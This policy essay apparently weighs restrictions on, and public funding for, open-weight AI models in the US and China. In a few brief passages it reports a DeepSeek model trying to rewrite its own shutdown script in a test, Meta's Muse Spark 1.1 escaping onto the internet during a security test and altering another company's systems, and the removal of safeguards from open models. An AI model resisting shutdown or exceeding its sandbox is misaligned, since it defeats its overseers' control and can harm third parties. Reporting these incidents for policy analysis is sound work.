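An American ban or licence would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedent is from the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle and the government said he needed an export licence. A federal appeals court ruled that the code was expressive enough to count as protected speech, even though it also had a practical function. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the court stressed that programmers write source code partly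 for other people to read. The court later agreed to reconsider the case at the government's request, so the ruling is a weak precedent.

In one respect, model weights are less like speech than source code is, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what the developer thinks. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* uses this to defend restrictions. It argues that a law against sharing dangerous weights would target what the weights do, and courts have repeatedly upheld laws of that kind even for source code, which expresses far more. Another Lawfare contributor takes nearly the opposite view, that language models have a claim to be treated as speech because developers build them out of human expression to produce more of it. A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, requiring the government to prove that a law serves a compelling purpose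 and restricts no more than it must.

The first view seems better for a narrow rule, such as one on help with biological weapons, and the second is stronger against a general ban on publishing large models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme regardless. Courts have generally expected schemes that license speech to have clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. Developers would want these safeguards even if weights turned out not to be speech, and litigation over a scheme without them could last years while open models kept improving.

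### Foreign developers and less visible users

The most obvious practical objection to a ban is that developers in other countries will keep publishing. An American ban on open weights in December 2026 would have stopped Amazon from releasing Ergo, but anyone could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on the same index. Unless Ergo is unusually good at something dangerous, the ban would have done little to limit attackers and would have deprived American companies of a domestic alternative.

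The June order gives some idea of what happens when a government restricts a model but rival models remain available. Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers the next day, advertising it as a model that any business in any country could run on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, Lawfare reports. Neither model could have been built that quickly, so the order did not cause the releases, but it gave them very good publicity. Cody argues that the government could not easily sustain the controls while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. "Comparable" overstates the rivals' abilities, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 well behind the best closed models at hacking. The government also got the extra safeguards it wanted.

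Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede domestic open-weight development the greatest single potential threat to that leadership. A writer in Just Security thinks export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI, though they may gain time. These arguments are a serious problem for anyone who wants restrictions to keep the United States ahead. They matter less to someone who wants restrictions only to gain a few months for repairing software.

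Gomes makes a different objection in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, which is that restrictions may move risky activity without reducing it. He compares three policies:

- If governments restrict open models and offer nothing in their place, users turn to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled hardware, where officials see less.
- If governments also subsidise access to monitored cloud services, more users stay where somebody can audit them, although people determined to avoid oversight still leave.
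- If governments allow open models and build controls into chips, people can share weights widely while inspectors check how they run them. Gomes prefers this policy.

His evidence for displacement comes from related markets. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisations had prohibited. Both examples show that people evade restrictions on things they want. But one concerns chips and the other public AI services, so neither shows what users of open-weight models do after a restriction on release.

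The argument also depends on officials being able to see those users now. A company that runs Kimi on a rented cluster is visible to its cloud provider and would probably obey a ban. A criminal who runs a modified model on private machines is already out of sight, so a ban would not make them harder to watch. Displacement is therefore most worrying for the large group in between, such as researchers, small firms and foreign governments, who have legitimate uses and might move to less careful suppliers. By a count that Gomes cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and nine of those have no AI chips in their regions. Many countries without such regions would have to send their data abroad if they could not download models.

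A delay should displace far fewer users than a ban, because most would rather wait three months for a legal model than break the law to get one. But if a similar Chinese model is already available, they can use it without doing either.

### The industry's statement

Thirty-two companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July 2026, asking American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face. More than 200 others signed later, including Google and Amazon.

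The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities use advanced AI without training it themselves, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and spread the profits among more companies. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but say defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. They add that closed models can fail too, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

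Most signatories would gain from the policy they recommend. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to anyone who runs a model privately, and Dell sells the servers. Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computing power for whichever model the customer picks. Hugging Face hosts the weights, and Meta and Mistral publish them. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that build on them, and Uber and Spotify are the sort of customers that benefit from cheaper AI. OpenAI is a less obvious signatory because it sells access to closed models, though it has also released the open gpt-oss models. These interests don't make the arguments wrong. Anthropic, which did not sign, also has a commercial interest, in having fewer free competitors.

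The statement's best argument is that open models help defenders. A hospital may not be allowed to send its code to an outside company, and a security team that depends on a closed model can lose access overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June. One reply is that developers can give defenders early access to a closed model, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon. This works well for large security firms but is less help to a small team in a country the developer doesn't serve.

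The comparison with open-source software is weaker. Outsiders can read a program, find the faulty line and publish a correction. They can test a model's weights, but nobody yet knows how to find a dangerous ability by reading the weights and reliably delete it. The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is sensible for a service the developer can switch off, but with published weights, it may be too late to act by the time harm is demonstrated.

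Uren sees an OpenAI test as a preview of that harm. The company had turned off its models' safeguards to measure their abilities, and poor containment led to an incident involving Hugging Face. Since people can quickly remove the safeguards from open models, he expects someone to do this to a capable one and misuse it.

MacCarthy, who gives the fullest reply from the other side, agrees that banning open models as a class is "a terrible idea", but objects that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves them out. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should excuse that version from the same tests. This seems right, and if anything, the tests should be stricter for open models, because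 the developer cannot correct a mistake once the weights are public.

MacCarthy also wants the government to ban any model that fails. Critics say that bad actors would download it abroad. He replies that laws against guns and pirated films are useful even though some people break them, and that American law can reach Hugging Face and the cloud companies. But the piracy example partly supports his critics, because pirated films are still easy to find.

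The campaign continued in early December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing their lower costs (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). Other proposals target only Chinese models. One would make American companies liable for hosting them, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table", according to Lawfare. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, objects that a ban based on nationality would hurt American start-ups and scientists, who regularly use open models. Such a ban would also be a poor safety measure, since it would treat a harmless Chinese translation model more harshly than a dangerous American one.

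### China's position on open release

Whether restrictions in other countries can work depends heavily on China, whose laboratories have published the strongest open-weight models since 2025. On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for countries to encourage open source, then raised the need to "ensure security and controllability" (Webster, 2026). Many observers took the first point as a promise that the releases would continue. Webster argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wants both open source and security, and has not decided how to balance them.

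Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that open release helps China make up for a shortage of computing power and gives Chinese chipmakers a common model to design for. But officials also worry about giving too much away. Nine days before Xi's speech, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS, a Washington think tank. A panel of Chinese legal scholars had suggested three tiers of regulation, as The Next Web reported in *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*. Developers would file a simple notice for basic tools, stronger models would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China.

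On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). It would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict tools for finding software flaws (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026). Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and anything already public would be exempt (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The consultation closed on 15 November.

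The Chinese draft exempts foreigners who use a model through a website or app, but applies when models containing restricted technology are deployed abroad. The American order of June controlled remote use instead, and American rules have not restricted published weights. China's approach is better suited to open models, because a government cannot recall weights once they are published. How much the draft restricts depends largely on how officials interpret "malicious code", since a good programming model can write some. The draft has not stopped releases so far. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights while the draft was pending, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's in early November.

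Chinese developers have also begun to set limits of their own. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that keeps its commitment to open weights but requires a separate approval for releasing them, so a model cleared for its website will not automatically qualify. The company will compare each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) and Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describe three tiers:

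| Tier | Ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open-weight model, below leading closed ones | Extra risk analysis, safeguards, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | Evidence of a safety margin below DeepSeek's red lines, and the committee's approval |

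DeepSeek will test every model intended for open release without the filters that protect its online service. In a test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

This is close to a private licensing system. A model that leads in only one dangerous area would still face the stricter rules. But, as with OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, the standard loosens whenever a competitor publishes a stronger open model. DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of top-tier models. It draws the committee from its own staff and invites outside experts when necessary. Liu doubts such promises will always hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

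### When a restriction would work

A restriction can keep an ability from attackers only if they can't already download a model that has it. Most new limits on hacking skill up to the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro would therefore fail, because that model is permanently public. A limit could still cover more advanced abilities that only the best closed models have, if it took effect before any developer published an equivalent model. Because open models trail closed ones by only a few months, this would require a licensing law already in force, with a threshold based on tests of specific dangerous abilities.

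A licence that delays a model's release by a few months would probably be enough to deal with the hacking risk, provided defenders could use the model during the delay and got their repairs to users before it ended. The government would also have to decide each case quickly and publish its criteria, to satisfy the courts and to stop officials from using the licence against companies they dislike. Models below the licensing threshold should stay free to download, which would leave most researchers and businesses with little reason to look for illegal ones.

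A limit on publishing models that can help make biological weapons would have to last for years, but without an agreement with China, an American limit would last only until a Chinese laboratory developed a model with the same ability and decided to publish it. MacCarthy suggests requiring any model sold in the United States to comply with American safety rules, which would give Chinese developers a reason to cooperate and American negotiators something to bargain with. The two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September, and a shared ban on publishing models that can help make biological weapons is narrow enough to be a realistic subject for it.

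## The case for and against public funding of open competition

Many American politicians would rather compete with Chinese open-weight models than restrict them. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that more open-source AI in America was key to pushing back against China (Revell 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Early advocates of funding AI mostly wanted to help a few trusted projects finish first, while today's proposals would support several developers and have them publish the results.

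### What governments already pay for

In 2025 the National Science Foundation committed $75 million, and the chipmaker Nvidia $77 million, to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit. In return, Ai2 and four universities must produce a fully open set of models for scientists. The project's computing cluster began operating in May 2026, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026).

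The Department of Energy mostly contributes data, expertise and computing power rather than cash. On 7 August 2026 it launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which invites companies, universities and laboratories to supply open-weight models, scientific data and fine-tuning work (Department of Energy, 2026). The announcement named no sum. The first product will be Genesis-Science-1, a model with roughly a trillion parameters from the start-up Arcee AI. According to Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), the company found the computing power itself and does the training, while the department's scientists provide data, choose problems and judge the results. By contrast, another start-up, Reflection AI, supplies models that the department can customise and uses the department's computing power, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). Reflection had not yet published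 a frontier open-weight model when it made that deal in May.

Both arrangements belong to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that one round of the programme's awards totalled $320 million, including $30 million for a consortium on AI models at Argonne National Laboratory. The money was for AI in science generally, so the total overstates the support for open models.

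The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill by Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), passed a House subcommittee on 1 September. It would have the Commerce Department identify what keeps people from using American open models, work with companies to remove those barriers, and publish comparisons of American and foreign models. Only models that US persons develop and release would qualify. Evans's summary mentions no subsidy, so the bill would promote open models more than fund them. The CREATE AI Act, which the House Science Committee passed in June, would do more for researchers who need hardware by making permanent a pilot programme that gives them computing power and data. White House support is uneven. Its August list of 15 critical technologies left out open-weight AI, as Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

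China's support goes further. In a joint report with the Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, which state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help them bear. The committees want Washington to respond, so they have a reason to stress the threat, but Chinese officials are fairly open about the policy. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". In Europe, Swiss public research institutions built the Apertus model themselves instead of paying a company to do it.

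The American sums are small compared with what frontier AI companies spend. At the rate Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026, the $152 million for Ai2's project would last about a day and a half.

### Five ways to support a developer

Governments can help open developers with or without paying them directly:

| Instrument | What the developer gets | When | Who loses if the model fails |
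|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Money or computing time | Before the work | The government |
| Procurement preference | Government customers | After release | The developer |
| Prize | A fixed sum for the first or best entry | After judging | The developer |
| Advance market commitment | A promised sum for any model that meets set criteria | On delivery | The developer |
| Legal safe harbour | Protection from a particular legal risk | While it keeps the conditions | The developer |

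A grant of computing time lets a small team train a model without signing a long contract. A start-up that wants 1,000 graphics processors often has to commit to two or three years to get a low price, as the newsletter Interconnects explains. A government with its own machines could lend them for the few months that a training run takes.

Under a procurement preference, agencies favour open models when they buy AI. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* lists practical advantages for laboratories, which can run an open model on internal machines, keep one version for years and adapt it to a specialised field. In November two House Republican chairmen asked President Trump to have agencies use American open-weight models and to give their developers access to federal computing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.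 They expected government use to give private customers more confidence. A strong preference could, however, leave an agency with a worse model than it would otherwise have bought.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) argues that prizes work best when the goal is clear but nobody knows which team or method will reach it. A 2010 law already lets the heads of federal agencies run prize competitions, and private organisations can put up the money. A prize for an open model whose safeguards survive a month of attempts to remove them would be much better than a prize for "a good open model", because "good" has no clear threshold.

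Antitrust law discourages competitors from coordinating, and the leading laboratories have asked Congress for protection so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving them a safe harbour in exchange for publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators have checked the risks. This would cost the government no money, and it would address a real complaint that American open models are released too irregularly for businesses to plan around them. But it might also hurt the start-ups that other programmes are trying to help. Arcee, for example, would struggle to sell its own work if OpenAI and Google had to give away something better.

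### An advance market commitment in numbers

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the government set criteria for performance and safety, then promise a sum to American developers whose open models meet them. The government would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. Hedlin thinks the programme would need tens of billions of dollars.

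Suppose a developer spends *C* on a model, has probability *p* of meeting the criteria, and expects to earn *R* from private customers if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It breaks even if the government's payment *P* satisfies

*p*(*P* + *R*) = *C*, so *P* = *C*/*p* − *R*.

With invented but plausible figures of $400 million for *C*, 50% for *p* and $150 million for *R*, the payment has to be

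$400 million ÷ 0.5 − $150 million = $650 million.

Without the payment, the developer would expect to earn $75 million on a $400 million project and would not start.

A grant of $325 million would also let the developer break even, and it would cost the government the same on average as the commitment, which pays out $650 million half the time. But under the commitment, the developer takes the risk. If the model fails, the government pays nothing, whereas with a grant it would lose $325 million. The commitment also means the government doesn't have to guess in advance which developer is good.

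Small changes to the terms can be expensive:

| Change | *C* | *p* | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400 million | 50% | $650 million |
| Investors require a 20% return | $480 million | 50% | $810 million |
| A stricter safety test | $440 million | 40% | $950 million |
| One payment, four equal rivals, one certain to win | $400 million | 25% | $1.45 billion |

The second row matters because a developer paid on delivery has to cover wages before then. Hedlin notes that some open-weight developers struggle to raise capital, and expects the promise of payment to attract investors. It probably would, but those investors will want a return, and a developer that can't find investors is better off with a grant.

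The last row describes something close to an ordinary prize. If only the first successful developer gets paid, each developer is less likely to recover its costs and has a reason to skip tests whose delay might let a rival finish first. Committing to pay every developer that qualifies by a distant deadline avoids most of that pressure, but it costs more if several succeed. A budget of $20 billion would pay for about 30 models at $650 million each, or 21 at $950 million.

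The government also doesn't know *C*. Arcee AI's *Building Open Intelligence* quotes a headline saying the company trained four models for $20 million. Those models were well behind the frontier, but a developer with similarly low costs would keep most of a $650 million payment as profit. Officials could ask developers to bid, then accept the lowest offers that meet the criteria, provided enough developers took part.

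Setting the performance criterion is harder. A fixed score might be out of date by the time Congress approved the money, because open models now match most new abilities of closed ones within months. A score relative to the best closed model would stay current, but it would pay developers to narrow the gap between open and closed models, which gives defenders time to prepare.

### Power and the number of competitors

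The political argument for funding is that a few companies should not control access to advanced AI. Publishing weights weakens that control in two ways. Any company with servers can offer the model, so competition between hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute argues. Other developers can also build harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a particular job. Brookings points out that the owner of a closed model will build only a limited number of these.

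Public money can encourage this competition in the market for AI services. It is much less likely to end the concentration of power at the frontier, because a project that spends in a year what Anthropic spends in days will not catch up by itself. A programme of Hedlin's size might catch up, but in race models, extra competitors make a catastrophe more likely. That is a reason to pay developers for something other than speed. The risk also depends on which developers get the money. A billion dollars for a company three months behind the leaders may well add a competitor to the race, while a grant to a university group that studies two-year-old methods does not.

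Subsidies can also create new favourites. Arcee was the only industry partner that the Department of Energy (2026) listed for its open models initiative, although the programme was accepting others. Nvidia funded half of Ai2's project, whose cluster runs on Nvidia chips. None of this is improper, but a company with an early government contract gets data, publicity and experience that help it win the next one, and a developer that depends on federal customers may hesitate to criticise federal policy. A commitment with published criteria reduces this problem because officials don't choose the recipients, but whoever writes the criteria can still favour a particular company's strengths.

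### Research that closed models do not allow

The case for funding safety research is stronger, at least for fully open models. NSF argues that powerful models have become too expensive for universities to build, which limits what academics can study. Ai2 publishes its training data and intermediate versions as well as its weights, so researchers can look for the causes of a model's behaviour. Yuan He, formerly of the University of Oxford, used Ai2's Olmo model to study how the frequency of names in the training data affects a model's factual knowledge. The study required counting names in the training data, so the weights alone would not have been enough.

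Ai2 also estimates that exploratory work sometimes takes up 82% of the effort of training a model. If another team could reuse all of that work, it would need only the remaining 18% of the effort. The true saving would be smaller, since a different model needs its own experiments.

The same calculation supports the objection that open research speeds everyone up. A careless company or a foreign military programme can reuse the experiments too, without having to publish anything in return. The harm is modest when Ai2 publishes models well behind the frontier, because the leading companies already know most of what it has found, but it would be serious if a public programme published the best methods in the world.

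Safety researchers may not need an open frontier competitor. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments on filtering training data, for example, used small models. Governments could also pay for independent researchers to examine closed models under supervision. This would give outsiders less to copy than an open release would, though the companies would keep some control over what researchers could see.

### An American alternative to Chinese models

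In October 2026, the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were Chinese. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading models, and that much of this use is hard to track. Someone can download a model, alter it, rename it and put it in a product that doesn't mention its origin. The committee compares this with the case of the Chinese company Huawei, whose equipment Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace.

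An American model of similar quality and price would plausibly win many of these customers. This would reduce their dependence on Chinese developers, who could change the licence for the next version or stop publishing. Subsidies would do very little to prevent misuse, because criminals could still download the Chinese model. An American model would also give attackers another choice, and may give Chinese developers better weights and methods to build on.

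Hedlin argues that if America and China both publish frontier models, both give something up when they agree to safety standards for them. If only China publishes them, an American proposal looks like an attempt to hold back Chinese industry. Hedlin also expects America to develop better safeguards, because it leads in safety research and has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. Hedlin compares sharing these safeguards to American help with Soviet nuclear safety.

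The argument about safeguards does not require competition, since a laboratory can publish a method for removing dangerous knowledge without publishing a powerful model. The argument about bargaining is stronger, but one or two strong American open models may be enough, and Amazon's Ergo already exists. A subsidy that officials present as a weapon against China could also make cooperation harder. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), a commentary in Chinese state media, presents Evans's bill as a sign that the United States is anxious and is turning technology into a geopolitical contest. Beijing's own aims are no less political, but at least some Chinese negotiators will describe the policy this way.

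### What the money could require

A government that pays for a model can set conditions without first passing a licensing law. It could require a developer to publish test results, document its training data, protect unreleased weights and give CAISI early access. These conditions would help make up for the administration's voluntary safety review, which appears to exclude open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association.

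The Energy Department already sets some conditions. It asks for models of known origin, and before making a final selection it checks offers of data and expertise for scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness for evaluation, and technical integration. People will also have to approve decisions by Genesis-Science-1 that involve safety, security, publication or the use of resources. These rules are sensible for a laboratory but less relevant to someone who downloads the weights and runs them elsewhere. The department's launch documents set no limit on a published model's dangerous abilities, and the programme ought to have one because biology is among its intended subjects.

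Conditions on public funding influence only developers who want the money. Meta or Amazon can publish a model without a federal grant, and strict terms may drive away all but the neediest applicants. But if many agencies buy only models that meet the same conditions, developers who never received a subsidy may also adopt them in order to sell to those agencies.

Governments could also fund better safeguards directly. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for more investment in models that resist tampering and in "unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Critics say current methods weaken useful abilities or are too easy to get around. Improving them is a good candidate for public money, since everyone would benefit but a company would gain little commercially from doing the work.

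Even so, funding for open models competes with other uses of the budget. Fist and colleagues want at least $84 million a year for CAISI and $80 million a year for a system to detect new pathogens. They also want the government to help repair widely used open-source software before attackers exploit its flaws. These measures would protect people from models already on the internet, which grants to American developers can't do.

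### What past funding has produced

The evidence on public funding of open models is thin and comes mostly from the funding's recipients. Ai2 credits the NSF project with supporting Molmo 2, an image and video model whose 8-billion-parameter version beat its 72-billion-parameter predecessor on important tests. It also cites Olmo Hybrid, which in some cases matched earlier models using about half the training data. Others can inspect both models. But Ai2 was building Olmo and Molmo models before the award, so nobody can tell how much of this work resulted from the grant.

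State support may have helped China's developers take the lead in open models, but they also had skilled engineers, a large home market and access to American models for distillation. Some experts attribute part of their success to the government, but no one has separated its contribution from those of the other factors. Some open developers evidently do not need public support. In America, Amazon produced the best open-weight model and can afford its own training, and Arcee trained its first models from scratch before it joined the Genesis programme.

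In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation made a $1.5 billion advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and manufacturers later supplied them on a large scale. But companies already had suitable vaccines on sale or late in development, so this is better evidence that such commitments can expand production than that they can lead to inventions. Vaccines also stay useful for years, whereas an open model may have a better rival within months.

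There seems to be no study of whether subsidies for open models have made developers race faster, or of whether safety conditions on such subsidies have changed what developers publish. The Genesis initiative is only four months old, but it could help answer the second question if the department recorded what applicants changed to qualify.

### Paying only for models below a danger level

A government can combine funding with restriction by paying for open models only when independent tests show that their dangerous abilities are below a set level. Özcan and colleagues similarly want openness to depend on evidence that a developer can manage the risks. The payment rewards developers who stay below the limit, and a licensing requirement can restrict those who don't want the money.

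The developer in the earlier example can publish a filtered model that would earn $150 million from private customers, or an unfiltered one that would earn $300 million because it is better at programming. A $650 million payment for the filtered version would raise its earnings to $800 million. But a chipmaker that expected an unfiltered model to bring in an extra $1 billion of sales would refuse the payment. The scheme therefore also needs a law for well-financed companies, and neither the payment nor the law would bind a laboratory in Beijing.

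A badly designed restriction makes the subsidy more expensive. If the same developer sees a one-in-five chance that officials will block its finished model for reasons it can't predict, its probability of success falls from 50% to 40%, and the payment it needs rises from $650 million to $850 million. Publishing clear limits before training begins would avoid much of that cost. It would also make the restriction more effective, because developers and users who have a good model they can legally use have less reason to evade the rules.

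*Deep Ignorance* suggests that a limit on biological knowledge would do little harm to a model's general performance. A limit on hacking ability is harder to combine with a demand for high performance, because hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming. It overlaps less with other skills. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was nearly as good as the closed models at mathematics but far worse at hacking. A programme could therefore set a fairly low limit on hacking if it funds help with mathematics, materials or old scientific software, but probably not if it funds the best general programming agent.

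Testers should measure the most dangerous version of the model they can make, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The government could also hold back part of the payment for a year and cancel it if outsiders cheaply restored a dangerous ability. That would give developers a reason to build safeguards that last, though it would not recall weights already released. The limit should be absolute, so that it doesn't loosen with every Chinese release. In 2024 NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, recommended that the government track the risks of open models and change its policy when they passed specified thresholds. The same measurements could determine when the subsidy ends and a ban on release begins.

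The Manhattan Institute's trade is similar, but its effects depend heavily on how old the models are at release. If American companies published models after a year, Chinese open models would probably already have overtaken them, so the releases would add little danger and give customers little reason to leave Kimi. If they published after three months, customers would have a real alternative, but evaluators would have to judge abilities that few attackers could yet get from any open model.
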